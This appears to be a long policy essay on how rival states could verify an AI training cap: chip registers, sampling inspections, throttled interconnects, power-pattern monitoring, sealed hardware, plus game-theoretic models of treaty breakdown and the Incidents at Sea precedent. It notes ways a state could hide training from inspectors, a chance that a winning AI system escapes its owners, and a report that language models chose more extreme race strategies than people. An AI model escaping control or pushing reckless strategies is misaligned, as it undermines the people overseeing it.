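Two long reports examine what inspectors could do instead. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, written for MIRI, Scher and Thiergart (2024) estimate how long each method would take to develop and install. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues ask which kinds of agreement states could check at all. Aaron Scher worked on both reports, so they are not fully independent. Both assume that inspectors would face a government with the skill and money to cheat.

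Harack and colleagues conclude that states could not yet check compliance with rules about what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. They say only "maybe" to whether states could, after the same five years, verify agreements to detect and respond to AI emergencies, which are closer to what A and B have in mind.

### What A and B would have to install

The first step is for each state to declare its AI chips and their locations. Scher and Thiergart would track chips rather than buildings, because developers can link many small sites into one training run and because fewer than 20 factories make the leading chips. New chips are therefore fairly easy to track from the factory, but older ones are harder because millions already exist and nobody has kept a central record. Scher and Thiergart think governments could set up a register in under a year.

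A state can show another state the chips it has declared on a register, but it can't easily show that it has no others. Scher and Thiergart doubt that satellites and spies could reliably find a secret data centre, because from a distance AI chips look much like other computers. They put more weight on watching the supply chain, with whistleblowers and intelligence work as a second check.

Next, inspectors carry out baseline inspections, in which they compare the list with what is in the building. They can check a random sample instead of every chip. Suppose A declares 100,000 chips at a site but has secretly moved 1,000 of them elsewhere. Inspectors who look for 300 chips chosen at random from the list have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If A has moved only 100, the chance falls to 26%.

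An inspection shows only where the chips are on that day. To cover the time between visits, both sides would need cameras inside the data centres and joint checks on everything that enters or leaves. The START nuclear treaty between Washington and Moscow had rules for this kind of continuous monitoring. Scher and Thiergart allow up to two years for the joint checks.

None of this shows what the chips are doing. The quickest way to limit what they can do is to slow the connections between them. To train a large model, thousands of chips must keep exchanging gradients, the corrections each chip works out from its share of the data. Chips that answer users' questions mostly take in and send out text. A and B could therefore divide their data centres into pods of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each pod and slow ones between pods. Inspectors could check the cabling without seeing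 any code. Scher and Thiergart think that this would take less than a year with existing equipment and that it may be one of the most effective methods if governments need verification soon.

If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, one pod would need about six years to perform 10^25 operations, but only 23 days to perform 10^23, the most that MIRI's draft treaty allows for further training of an existing model. The slow connections might also rule out image and video services. Better ways of spreading training across distant chips could defeat the method.

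Inspectors could also monitor electricity use and network traffic. Training tends to keep chips busier than answering questions does. In Scher and Thiergart's illustration, the chips run at 40% of their maximum speed in training and 20% when answering questions. A could disguise training by running it at half speed, which would only double the time it takes. To counter this, they propose giving inspectors brief access to the code, so that they can watch an approved job run and record its pattern of power use and traffic. Afterwards, inspectors would compare only the patterns. They think this could work within two years, but earlier studies of this method did not involve an operator trying to deceive inspectors. Inspectors would also need to see the code again whenever A changed its models substantially, which could be often in a takeoff.

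Trusted hardware would make these measurements harder to fake. One design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), seals an AI chip in a box with a second processor that monitors it, and disables the chip if someone tampers with the box. Scher and Thiergart expect that adding this security to existing chips would take one to three years, and that building it into new chips would take two to five years, including the time for the new chips to replace old ones.

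Harack and colleagues are more hopeful about devices placed elsewhere in the data centre, such as in the networking equipment, which they think could take as little as several months of focused work. Such devices can use older technology that both sides can inspect or even manufacture together, whereas nobody can check the whole structure of a leading AI chip without destroying it. The AI Futures Project's 2026 estimate for the monitoring equipment in Plan A is longer, at a year or two. Harack and colleagues also say that it is still unclear how difficult, costly and fast it would be to install network devices on a large scale, and that serious work should begin at least a year before full-scale verification. Several months is therefore a best case for a device, and A and B shouldn't plan their whole system around it.

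The most thorough check is to repeat some of the work. A keeps a record of each training run, including the data, the settings and regular snapshots of the model. A data centre that both sides trust then re-runs short segments to see whether it gets the same results. Scher and Thiergart allow one to five years for this. The main obstacle is establishing that trust, because either government might have hidden a weakness in the data centre's chips or other equipment.

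Re-running only tests the work that A has declared, so inspectors also need to know how much computing capacity that work leaves unaccounted for. The site described earlier performs 4 × 10^19 useful operations a second, so it could perform about 3.1 × 10^26 during a 90-day cap. If inspectors account for 95% of that, the other 5% is enough for a secret run of about 1.6 × 10^25 operations, roughly four times what DeepSeek-R1 took to train. To keep the remainder below 10^25, they would have to account for about 97%.

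Checking how much computation a training run used is harder because even honest operators' chips often repeat calculations to save memory. In Scher and Thiergart's example, a run declared at 10^25 operations used 1.5 × 10^25. A dishonest operator could hide forbidden training in a gap of that size.

### The latest date to start

If installing verification takes *L* months and danger follows the trigger by *D* months, work must begin at least *L* − *D* months before the trigger. If installation takes 12 months and danger follows the trigger by four, the minimum lead time is eight months.

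Starting eight months before the trigger would be too late for A and B. Their 90-day cap ends a little over three months after the trigger, so equipment that starts working in the fourth month would miss all of it. To check the cap from its first day, A and B would have to start almost 12 months before the trigger. The table applies both deadlines to Scher and Thiergart's estimates.

| Method | Months needed | Latest start, to be ready when the danger arrives | Latest start, to be ready when the cap begins |
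|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register, chip counts, slower connections | Up to 12 | 8 months before the trigger | About 12 months before |
| Joint checks at the doors, power and traffic patterns | Up to 24 | 20 | About 24 |
| Sealed processors added to existing chips | 12 to 36 | 8 to 32 | About 12 to 36 |
| Re-running samples of training | 12 to 60 | 8 to 56 | About 12 to 60 |
| New chips with security built in | 24 to 60 | 20 to 56 | About 24 to 60 |

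None of these figures includes the time needed to negotiate access. If that took as long as New START took to negotiate and sign, it would add nearly a year, although engineers could develop some of the equipment in the meantime.

Anthropic's figures show how soon such a deadline can arrive. If A and B had set their trigger at the point where Claude leads half of Anthropic's AI research, it would be reached in February 2027 under the first projection given earlier and in October 2026 under the second. To check the cap from its first day, they would have had to start a 12-month installation in February 2026 or October 2025, respectively. Even the eight-month deadline would have been June or February 2026. Washington and Beijing did not agree to hold a dialogue on AI until May.

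State B also needs some access before the trigger to learn that state A has reached it. Monitoring of power and traffic patterns has to start early too, because inspectors must record normal work before they can recognise a change.

The number of chips that inspectors need to watch also grows while they prepare, because algorithms keep improving. A model that took 10,000 chips to train in 2022 took only about 1,000 two years later. If A and B decide today to monitor only sites large enough to train a dangerous model, and installation takes two years, much smaller sites will be able to train one by the time the equipment works.

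The estimates in both reports also depend on political will. Scher and Thiergart assume a worldwide commitment like the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Most of the verification work has to come before any shock that might produce such a commitment, so the estimates are probably too short.

If the trigger came before the equipment was ready, A and B could still check a complete shutdown. Inspectors can tell from a data centre's electricity use whether its chips are running, provided they know about any generators on site. But a shutdown would cut off ordinary customers and perhaps critical services, so Scher and Thiergart would keep it for emergencies or short transitions. They also point out that access can often replace technology. For example, inspectors who can read all the code on A's chips need few new devices to tell whether A is training a model.

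### What monitoring gives away

A state is unlikely to grant a rival the access that verification requires. Harack and colleagues draw on a 2020 article by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, *Why Arms Control Is so Rare*, to explain why. Monitoring good enough to show that a state is complying may also expose secrets that make the state easier to attack. Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors in Iraq partly because he feared that foreign powers would use what they learned about his security apparatus against him. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification system, partly because inspectors might see the trade secrets of civilian biotechnology companies.

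For A, even the list of data centres is sensitive. If B is considering sabotage, as the theory of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction predicts, B could use the list to choose targets. Armed forces that rely on AI will not want a rival to know where all their chips are. Access to code could also reveal A's research methods, so the leading state has more to lose than the one trailing it.

Harack and colleagues say that the severity of the trade-off depends on how sensitive the information is, how much a check reveals beyond compliance, and what the rival already knows. If B's intelligence services have already found A's data centres, A gives away little by listing them. Most proposals to ease the trade-off try to make each check reveal less.

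One approach uses confidential computing, a feature of recent chips such as Nvidia's H100 that lets two parties run a calculation on private data and see only the result. As state A's chips run, they produce cryptographic commitments, short strings calculated from the data without revealing it. State A later sends the encrypted data to a neutral data centre that both states have built and guard together. If the data match the earlier strings, A has not altered its record. Programs that both states have reviewed then test the record against the rules and report the result, and the data centre deletes the data.

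In a second version, devices in the network produce the strings, so A and B don't have to trust the AI chip for that step. They could use both versions at once, and a cheater would then have to defeat two separate systems.

A matching string proves that the record is genuine but not that it is complete. Inspectors would still have to check that A had no unmonitored chips or cables. Scher and Thiergart also doubt that today's chips could protect the secrets stored on them from a government with physical access. The neutral data centre would hold some of both countries' most valuable information, and the two would have to agree on where to build it.

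Automated tests may also miss something that an expert would notice, but an expert who examines A's data may remember what they see. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors could live on site for a time with limited contact with home, since in a fast-moving field what they learn there may be out of date within months or a couple of years. But B might want that knowledge most during a takeoff, when a few months' advantage could be decisive.

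Zero-knowledge proofs would reveal even less, because they let A prove mathematically that it followed a rule without showing anyone the underlying data. In principle, they would remove the need for a neutral data centre. But they require so much computing that, according to Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, they are practical only for narrow uses in AI.

Harack and colleagues suggest hiding the location of military chips by putting small data centres in shipping containers. Both sides would inspect a container at a shared facility and seal it, and its owner could then move it anywhere. Sensors inside would keep reporting whether anyone had opened it and what kind of work it was doing. If a container lost contact for more than an agreed time, its owner would have to bring it back for inspection.

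B might still find the containers by setting off an electromagnetic pulse or a small earthquake and noting when each container's sensors recorded it. Shielding and less precise sensors would make this harder. Owners could not open a container to repair a broken chip without another inspection. Harack and colleagues call the idea highly speculative.

### If no agreement follows

If verification is set up in advance, A and B must accept some of these risks before they know whether the trigger will ever come or whether their agreement will last that long. If the agreement collapses, A can send the inspectors home and remove the cameras, but B will still have the information it gained about A's chips and data centres.

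Cryptographic commitments could reduce this loss. A could let the equipment produce its short strings now and keep the data at home. If the trigger came, A would open the records, and B could check months of past work against the strings. If it never came, B would have only the strings, which reveal little beyond how often A produced them. Harack and colleagues note that a state may prefer delays like this because they ease its security concerns. But B could not check A's work before the trigger.

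Equipment that can stop chips is more dangerous to leave in place than equipment that only measures what they do. A flexHEG could block a forbidden computation, and authorised parties could change its rules after installation. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse see the ability to block as a strength, because punishing a violation after a catastrophe would be useless. To keep one state from taking control, they would require several parties to approve each change. Harack and colleagues worry that a rival could misuse an emergency shut-off in war or in industrial competition. They add that the shut-off might almost never work if a few states could veto its use. With only two states, requiring both to approve gives each a veto. A and B could avoid these problems by installing only measuring equipment and leaving each state to enforce its own cap.

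Monitoring is also easier to accept if a government has other uses for it. According to both reports, many of the same methods could check whether a country's own companies obey its laws. The Chip Security Act, a US bill proposed in 2025, would require advanced American chips to report their location, mainly to prevent smuggling. Governments can keep AI data centres away from sensitive military sites, so that inspectors could enter later without seeing anything else of value.

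Much of the development needs no foreign inspectors. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, recommends that any American government project to build AGI include a team working on ways to verify possible international agreements. Scher and Thiergart estimate that sealed processors would take one to two years to develop and another year to manufacture and fit. If either state developed them in advance, and the other were satisfied that the design had no hidden weaknesses, the time needed after an agreement would fall from two or three years to about one. The research consortium that IFP proposes could do some of this work.

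A might still refuse to install monitoring equipment. If it expects to stay ahead, it has little reason to make a cap on its own training easier to enforce and harder to exceed unnoticed. Its chipmakers might object to foreign engineers examining their designs. A might also worry that B would take the monitors as a sign that A was ready to stop, and demand stricter terms. Limiting the equipment and making B accept the same would ease that last worry. It would not do much to persuade a state that expects to win the race, because such a state gains little from being able to prove that it has slowed down.

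## Why a promise made early may fail when the stakes rise

Suppose A accepts the monitors anyway because, at signing, neither state expects to get far ahead. Some years later, the trigger is met when A is well ahead, and the agreement requires A to cap its training. A would give up much more by complying than seemed likely when it signed, and no court or police force can make it comply.

### The commitment problem

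Political scientists have studied this difficulty as a cause of war. War destroys things, so two rivals could both do better by dividing the prize according to their chances of winning. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational leaders sometimes fight anyway. States may hide or exaggerate their strength to get a better deal. They may also face a commitment problem, in which both sides now prefer a bargain to war, but one would later gain by breaking it and no higher authority can enforce it.

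Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out when a coming shift in power has this effect. Suppose states A and B dispute a prize worth 1, a war would destroy a fifth of it, and both care mainly about the long run. Each has an even chance of winning today, so B can expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 from fighting now. Next year A's chance will be 80%. A could then expect 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 from a war and will accept no less, which leaves B at most 0.36, so B does better by attacking this year.

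Both would be better off with a deal that gave B 0.45 permanently than with a war. A would sign it today, since 0.55 is more than the 0.40 it would get from a war. But B knows that A will be able to demand 0.64 next year, so B has little reason to trust A's promise. If A's chance were going to rise only to 70%, B could expect 0.44 from waiting and would keep the peace.

Under Powell's general condition, bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more in one period than the two sides save by not fighting. In the example, what A can secure by force rises by 0.24 in a year, while the two sides save only 0.20 by keeping the peace. If the same shift took ten years, A could make concessions as its power grew, and B would never reach a year in which waiting left it worse off than a war. A takeoff could compress the shift into months. B would then have reason to act before A pulls ahead, by sabotage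 or by leaving the agreement to race, even if A means to honour the cap.

A pause also changes the balance of power, because every month that A stops gives B time to catch up. Powell considers similar bargains over land, such as the Golan Heights, where giving up ground today weakens a state's position tomorrow. He cites Fearon's result that such states can keep making concessions without a war as long as each one shifts power only a little. Powell shows that this can fail if a small concession shifts power a lot, as when one more mile gives the enemy a mountain pass. An AI system that can run research without people might cause a similar shift. Two states could then trade small restraints for years and still fail to agree on the one that covers such a system.

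*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's two causes of war to superintelligence and concludes that commitment problems especially add to the risk of a pre-emptive attack before one state develops it. Fearon himself doubted that the advantage of striking first had ever been so great that leaders thought attacking was best whatever the other side did. He pointed out that even Europe's leaders in July 1914 had previously lived at peace with the same weapons. He thought fear of a rival's growth was a more common motive, and AI gives states plenty of reason for that fear.

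### When cheating costs something later

Rivals often keep agreements without an enforcer because a state that cheats loses the benefits of future cooperation. Suppose states A and B each earn C in every period while both comply. A state that breaks the agreement earns T once, before the other side reacts, and P in every later period. Let *d* be the weight a government gives to the next period compared with this one.

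Complying for ever is worth C + *d*C + *d*²C and so on, which adds up to C/(1 − *d*). Cheating is worth T + *d*P/(1 − *d*). Compliance is at least as good when

*d* ≥ (T − C)/(T − P).

With C = 3, P = 1 and T = 5, the bar is 2/4, or 0.5. If a takeoff raises T to 20 and changes nothing else, the bar rises to 17/19, or about 0.89.

Whether a government meets that threshold depends partly on how quickly the other side detects cheating. A government that discounts the future by 10% a year gives next year a weight of 0.9. If B needs a year to detect cheating, each period lasts a year and the deal barely survives at T = 20. If B needs two years, the weight falls to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and A cheats. At T = 5, the deal would survive a delay of more than six years. The weight also falls if the deal might end for other reasons. If there is a 30% chance each year that something like a change of government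 will end the deal whatever A does, the yearly weight falls to 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. That is enough to sustain the deal at T = 5 but far too little at T = 20.

Higher stakes do not always break a deal. If a takeoff multiplied all three payoffs by four, to 12, 4 and 20, the bar would stay at 0.5. A deal is in danger when the reward for cheating grows faster than the two sides' gain from cooperating instead of racing. Advance promises are therefore safer if restraint becomes more valuable in a takeoff, for example because both governments come to see unrestrained racing as much worse than they did at signing.

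A promise that both sides expect to fail later can fail at once. Suppose *d* is 0.8 and everyone knows that T will jump from 5 to 20 next year. The deal will then collapse, and each state will earn 1 a period from next year, whatever it does now. Those later earnings are worth 4 today. Cheating this year brings 5 + 4 = 9, while complying brings 3 + 4 = 7, so both cheat this year, perhaps by building a secret data centre. The same reasoning then applies to the year before.

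This unravelling happens only if the date of the jump is known. If the jump could come in any period, then with the same numbers both states keep their promises until it happens, as long as its chance is at most 37.5% per period. So uncertainty about when a takeoff will begin may help early promises last until the trigger, but not after it.

### A breakout that ends the contest

All this assumes that the cheated state survives to retaliate. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Expecting to deal with each other for a long time can't protect them, because the victim of a betrayal may not survive to retaliate.

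For AI, let W be what a state earns per period, for good, if its breakout succeeds, and L what it earns per period, for good, if the breakout fails. If the breakout succeeds with probability *p*, compliance is at least as good when

C ≥ *p*W + (1 − *p*)L.

With C = 3, W = 10 and L = 0, a state complies only if *p* is 0.3 or less. This limit doesn't depend on the weight a state puts on the future, so a patient government is as tempted to break the agreement as an impatient one. A mild response to a failed attempt lowers the limit. If the state that failed could go back to ordinary racing and earn 1, the limit would fall to 2/9, or about 0.22.

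Monitoring works by lowering *p*. Suppose a breakout succeeds 60% of the time if nobody notices it and always fails if the other side catches it in time. Monitors that catch half of all attempts reduce *p* to 0.3, which is just low enough for the state to comply. W falls if a state fears losing control of its own AI. If its leaders see a 40% chance that a winning system would escape them, and value that outcome at 0, then W is 6 instead of 10 and they will comply at any *p* up to 0.5. The table shows the share of attempts that monitors must catch in each case, and what happens if the prize triples.

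| Prize from a controlled win | Chance of losing control | W | Highest *p* at which the state complies | Attempts monitors must catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | None | 10 | 0.30 | 50% |
| 10 | 40% | 6 | 0.50 | 17% |
| 30 | None | 30 | 0.10 | 83% |
| 30 | 40% | 18 | 0.17 | 72% |

Shared fear can thus partly replace inspectors. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) argues along these lines that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence. But A itself has to be afraid. Inspectors can't make it so, and a laboratory that believes it has solved the control problem will tell its government that W is 10. If early automated systems behave well, leaders may also become less afraid just as the prize grows.

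### Racing when disaster would hit everyone

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model this choice more fully. Two firms each choose how fast to develop AI, from a standstill to full speed, while safety research advances at a fixed pace. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, a disaster that ends both firms' profits can strike at any time. Firms that keep level with safety research are "pacing". The paper is about companies, but Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

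In one example, a firm's full-speed progress adds 2 to the growth rate of its profits, its rival's full-speed progress subtracts 1, and safety moves at half of full speed. If both firms race, each one's profits grow at 2 − 1 = 1. If both slow to the pace of safety, profits grow at half that rate. Racing together therefore adds 0.5 to growth, and if the rate of disaster from racing is below 0.5, the firms can't sustain permanent pacing. A firm that slows to the pace of safety while its rival races gives up half of the 2 it gains from its own progress, a loss of 1. If the disaster rate is above 1, a firm in the lead gains by slowing for a while even against a rival that never slows, so the two can't settle into racing permanently. Between 0.5 and 1, either pattern can last, and which one the firms follow depends on what each expects of the other.

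Faster safety research lowers both limits because a firm gives up less by waiting for it. If safety research moved at 90% of full speed, the limits would be 0.1 and 0.2.

In the middle range, firms can sustain pacing by threatening to race forever after any breach, much as in the repeated game above. The threat weakens if breaches stay hidden. Suppose a firm keeps its newest models secret for six months and races while its rival paces at half speed. When the rival finds out, the cheater is ahead by three months of full-speed work, and it keeps that lead if both then race. Fudenberg and Koh show that pacing survives only if breaches are detected soon enough. If the disaster rate doesn't vary with how far ahead of safety the firms are, the longest tolerable delay in detection is zero at the bottom of the range and grows without bound as the rate nears the top. They suggest that evaluators embedded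 in companies could shorten the delay. However, a rival government would need the findings much sooner than METR published its own on Anthropic.

Two features of the model should worry a government that wants to use it. First, when the firms start unequal, the leader in the pacing equilibrium waits while the follower runs at full speed until it catches up. Washington would find that very hard to accept. Second, a firm can earn more than its rival but can never put it out of business. The threat to race forever deters cheating because the cheated firm can always carry it out. If one state could break out and disarm the other, that deterrent would fail and each side would again have a reason to act first.

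### Doubting a partner without wanting to cheat

A state that doesn't want to cheat may still refuse to pause. In the earlier game where A and B both preferred a mutual pause to any other outcome, A paused only if it thought B was more than two-thirds likely to pause too. Game theorists call this kind of problem a stag hunt. Fearon thought states could easily solve it by communicating, and he found it far-fetched that two states would miss the better outcome if coordination were the only obstacle.

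*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, July 2026) gives reasons why talking may not be enough. In its model, two firms advance at full speed until they stop for good, and the risk of disaster ends once both have stopped. If each sees the other's decisions immediately, neither goes beyond a certain point, because a firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice and stop too. If news travels slowly, the firm that stops falls behind until its rival notices, and the disaster can still happen. If the delay is long enough, both may race until the disaster happens.

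The model then adds uncertainty, with each firm thinking its rival may be a type that never stops. With the numbers used for the paper's charts, a firm values an immediate stop by both at 10, racing forever at about 1.2, and stopping while the other never does at about 0.7. A firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay.

If that time averages two periods, the paper's formulas imply that both firms race to disaster when each puts the chance that its rival is reasonable below about 9%. Above about 17%, a reasonable firm is willing to stop first, and two reasonable firms are unlikely to race forever. In between, reasonable firms can stop together at a common date, but they can also get stuck racing. Stopping together takes about half as much trust as stopping first, which is an argument for agreeing on a trigger to set the date.

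These percentages are low because the assumed danger is extreme: a disaster rate of 1 per period, or about a 63% chance of disaster in each period of racing. If the rate is 0.6, stopping first requires about 38% trust and stopping together about 45%, so the common date no longer reduces the trust required. Governments that disagree about how dangerous AI is would also disagree about how much trust they need.

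Better monitoring can make rivals less willing to stop unless it is fast enough. Suppose two firms each think there is about an 8% chance that the other is reasonable. If news of what the other is doing takes three periods on average to arrive, they can stop together, because a firm that kept going while it checked on its rival would run a large risk of disaster. If news takes one period, waiting is less risky, so each firm prefers to keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped, and neither stops. Only when news takes about half a period is a firm better off stopping first. For A and B, monitoring that is good enough to make both wait, but too slow to reassure whichever stops first, could be worse than less monitoring.

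Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, described the paper in August in issue 468 of his newsletter, *Import AI*. He concluded that a slowdown would need ways to share and check information, and saw parallels with nuclear arms control. His summary includes the warning about transparency, which is hard to reconcile with his advice, broadly, to have more of it. Trust and fast detection have to improve together, and Washington and Beijing have too little of either.

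One state's word won't settle another's doubts. Fearon gives the example of Japan before its 1904 war with Russia. Japanese leaders knew their army was better than the Russians believed, but Russia had no reason to accept a mere announcement, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning less likely. A state that has stopped its AI training is in a similar position, because a state that hadn't stopped would make the same claim.

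Experiments give another reason to doubt early promises. In one game, people play rival companies and choose in each round to develop safely, which moves them forward by 1 step, or unsafely, which moves them by 1.5. The unsafe choice always has the higher payoff within the round, but each one adds to the risk that the company will lose everything at the end. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players developed less safely when they fell behind. If governments behave like these players, B will be most tempted to cheat when monitors show it that A is ahead. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports that leading language models followed more extreme strategies in such races than people did, which is a reason for care if leaders ask AI systems for advice in a crisis.

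### Reopening the terms at the trigger

A state that has gained the upper hand can ask for a better agreement instead of breaking the existing one. In Fearon's model, a state that grows stronger demands the most the other side will accept, and it can't credibly promise beforehand not to.

Suppose a cap on training is worth 10 to A and B together, and they agree to share it equally. Without the cap, the leader would get 7 from racing and the other side 1. Before anyone knows who will lead, each expects an average of 4 from racing, so both prefer the 5 they would get under the cap. At the trigger, A turns out to be the leader and will insist on at least the 7 it could get by racing. B will accept as little as 1, so the cap can survive if A gets between 7 and 9. B might give A the extra by granting it a larger share of the permitted chips or by dropping its objections to American export controls.

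Both sides may therefore keep holding back even after the agreed terms fail, which is better than a race. But the two governments would have to bargain over those 2 disputed units with the cap due to start within seven days. The agreement would also no longer insure either side against losing, because the winner could refuse to keep its promises. That insurance was the reason Forethought gave for agreeing early. A pause could still benefit both sides, because racing is dangerous for the leader too.

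A can reopen the terms without admitting it. It could dispute the measurement, since METR's figures have wide ranges, or use a withdrawal clause like the one Finke recommends and offer to return on new conditions. Both sides may also want to reopen the terms. If automated research turns out to be very profitable and nothing has gone wrong yet, the two governments can agree to raise the threshold on the day they reach it. Other countries would share the danger but have no say in a two-party agreement.

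Punishments can also be renegotiated. In the repeated game, each side earns 1 per period after a breach and could earn 3 by resuming cooperation, so the victim has a reason to forgive. With T = 5, a cheater gains 2 immediately and loses 2 in each period of punishment, so if it expects forgiveness after one period, it comes out slightly ahead because it discounts the later loss. With T = 20, the gain is 17, and even a perfectly patient state would cheat unless it expected the punishment to last at least nine periods. The state imposing the punishment would also lose 2 in each of those periods.

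## The Incidents at Sea Agreement and its US-China counterparts

Rivals find it easier to keep an agreement when they would gain little by breaking it. The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement set rules for how American and Soviet naval ships and aircraft would behave when they met at sea. The U.S. Navy's *INCSEA 2019 Statement* (2019) reports that American and Russian officers were still holding the yearly review in July 2019, long after the Soviet Union dissolved. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) cites the agreement as a precedent for the AI talks between the United States and China.

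### How the two navies came to agree

By the mid-1960s Soviet ships were challenging American ones around the world. Crews on both sides steered at each other's ships, flew low over them, aimed weapons at them and shone searchlights at their bridges. In the Sea of Japan, Soviet warships collided with the destroyer USS Walker, which was trying to keep them from disrupting flights from an aircraft carrier. On 25 May 1968 a Soviet bomber that had made several close passes of the carrier USS Essex crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing its whole crew.

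The United States had already proposed talks that March. The Soviet Union accepted in November 1970, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and delegations met in Moscow in October 1971 and in Washington the following May. Each session lasted nine days. Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, credits the short talks to naval staffs who treated the matter as practical and avoided political attention. The head of the Soviet Navy and the US Secretary of the Navy signed the agreement on 25 May 1972, during President Nixon's summit in Moscow.

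The negotiations took only 18 days, but they ended 50 months after the American invitation, and Washington spent 32 of those months waiting for an answer. If the length of the tasks that AI systems can handle doubled every four months, it would grow 256-fold in 32 months. The 2026 talks on AI also lack the privacy that Smith thinks helped the navies, because presidents and a Treasury secretary have announced each step to reporters.

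### What the agreement requires

The Incidents at Sea Agreement requires commanders to follow the international regulations for preventing collisions and keep well clear of the other side's ships. They may not hinder ships that are manoeuvring in formation, launching aircraft or taking on supplies at sea. A ship may shadow the other fleet, but only from a distance that avoids "embarrassing or endangering the ships under surveillance". Neither side may simulate an attack, launch objects towards a passing ship or light up its bridge. Pilots may not perform aerobatics over ships or drop dangerous objects near them. After the first review meeting, a 1973 protocol extended the ban on simulated attacks to non-military ships.

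Ships that meet also use agreed signals. FAS quotes some from a 2008 US Navy instruction. "UY2" means that the sender is preparing missile exercises, and "ZL3" means that the sender has received the other ship's signal but not understood it. As a rule, each navy gives three to five days' notice of anything that could endanger ships or aircraft. Officers attached to the two embassies pass on information about incidents, and the two sides meet every year to review how the agreement is working.

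Many of these rules are conditional commitments. For example, if a ship comes near a carrier that is launching aircraft, it must stay out of the way. Both captains can see when the trigger is met, so no outside body has to declare it, and the crews can check compliance by eye and radar. The agreement doesn't need an exit condition either, because keeping clear of a carrier is only a small burden, even if the rule is permanent.

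The agreement doesn't limit the number of each side's ships or weapons. It binds the two armed forces but not fishing boats or coastal police, and it applies only outside territorial waters. It also sets no minimum distance between ships. The Soviet delegation asked for one, but the Americans refused. Captains therefore have to judge for themselves what "well clear" means, but each navy can go on watching the other. Pedrozo (2012), in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, compares the Soviet request to China's later efforts to push American surveillance away from its coast.

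### How it held up

The agreement faced a severe test 17 months after it was signed, when nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean to support opposing sides in the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973. The two navies had no serious incident with each other, and Pedrozo, a retired US Navy captain and lawyer, partly credits the agreement. But the two governments also used their hotline during the war to avoid miscalculation, so it is hard to say how much the naval rules contributed.

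Pedrozo reports that the number of incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years of the agreement. His claim that the agreement "all but eliminated" unsafe flying and ship handling is hard to reconcile with 40 incidents a year. The fall began while relations were improving generally, as the Moscow summit suggests, so some of it might have happened without the agreement.

The 1980s give better evidence, because relations were much worse by then. In 1983 Navy Secretary John Lehman described this part of US-Soviet relations as "getting better rather than worse", and in 1985 he said that incidents were far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s. His navy had reason to be proud of the agreement, but he had little reason to flatter Moscow.

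In the worst known incident of the decade, two Soviet frigates deliberately bumped the USS Yorktown and the USS Caron off Crimea on 12 February 1988. The American ships had entered waters claimed by the Soviet Union to challenge its rule that foreign warships needed permission to pass through. The agreement did not apply there, and the two governments disagreed about whether the ships had a right to be there rather than how they should be steered.

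They settled that dispute nineteen months later, in September 1989, when Moscow accepted that warships could pass peacefully through territorial waters without giving notice or asking permission. Pedrozo thinks this was possible because both countries had large navies and wanted them to be able to sail everywhere, and that the 1972 agreement worked for the same reason. If he is right, rules of conduct depend on some prior agreement about what each side is entitled to do.

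### The American and Chinese versions

In the mid-1990s, while the United States and China negotiated over safety at sea, some experts wanted them to copy the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, but American officials declined. In January 1998 the two countries instead signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which set up meetings between their armed forces to discuss safety.

Three years later, on 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 reconnaissance plane about 70 miles off the Chinese island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot ejected and disappeared at sea. The damaged EP-3 made an emergency landing on Hainan, and China held its crew for eleven days. Calls on the hotline went unanswered, and the US ambassador had to negotiate the crew's release without agreed terms for returning a plane or its crew. The 1998 agreement gave the two militaries a forum to discuss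 the collision afterwards, but they did not hold a special meeting under it until September.

The two countries disagreed about whether the plane had a right to be there. China claims the right to restrict foreign military activity in its exclusive economic zone, which extends up to 200 nautical miles from the coast. The United States says that foreign armed forces may operate and gather intelligence there without permission. According to the Congressional Research Service (2017), this dispute appears to underlie incidents between the two countries' ships and aircraft in 2001, 2002, 2009, 2013 and 2014. A rule about safe distances can make such encounters less dangerous, but it doesn't resolve the dispute, because China wanted the US operations to stop.

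Pedrozo opposed a US-China version of the 1972 agreement for several reasons, some of which are weaker now. One was that it would flatter a Chinese navy with no aircraft carriers, but China commissioned its first carrier later that year. His objection that an agreement between navies would not cover China's civilian ships and aircraft is stronger. Between 2005 and 2009, most of the ships and aircraft that harassed the Americans belonged to China's ocean and fisheries agencies, not its navy. In March 2009, two cargo ships directed by Chinese government vessels tried to snag the cable that the surveillance ship USNS Impeccable was towing, then stopped in front of the ship.

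He also feared that Beijing would use the talks to win a minimum distance from its territory for American flights, then fewer flights, and finally none. The two countries have since reached agreements that test this fear. In April 2014 they and other Pacific nations adopted the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, which covers safe speeds and distances, the wording of radio messages, and what to do if a ship breaks down. China had opposed earlier drafts that might have given the code legal force. That November the American and Chinese defence ministries signed two memoranda, one on notifying each other of major military activities and the other on behaviour when their forces meet.

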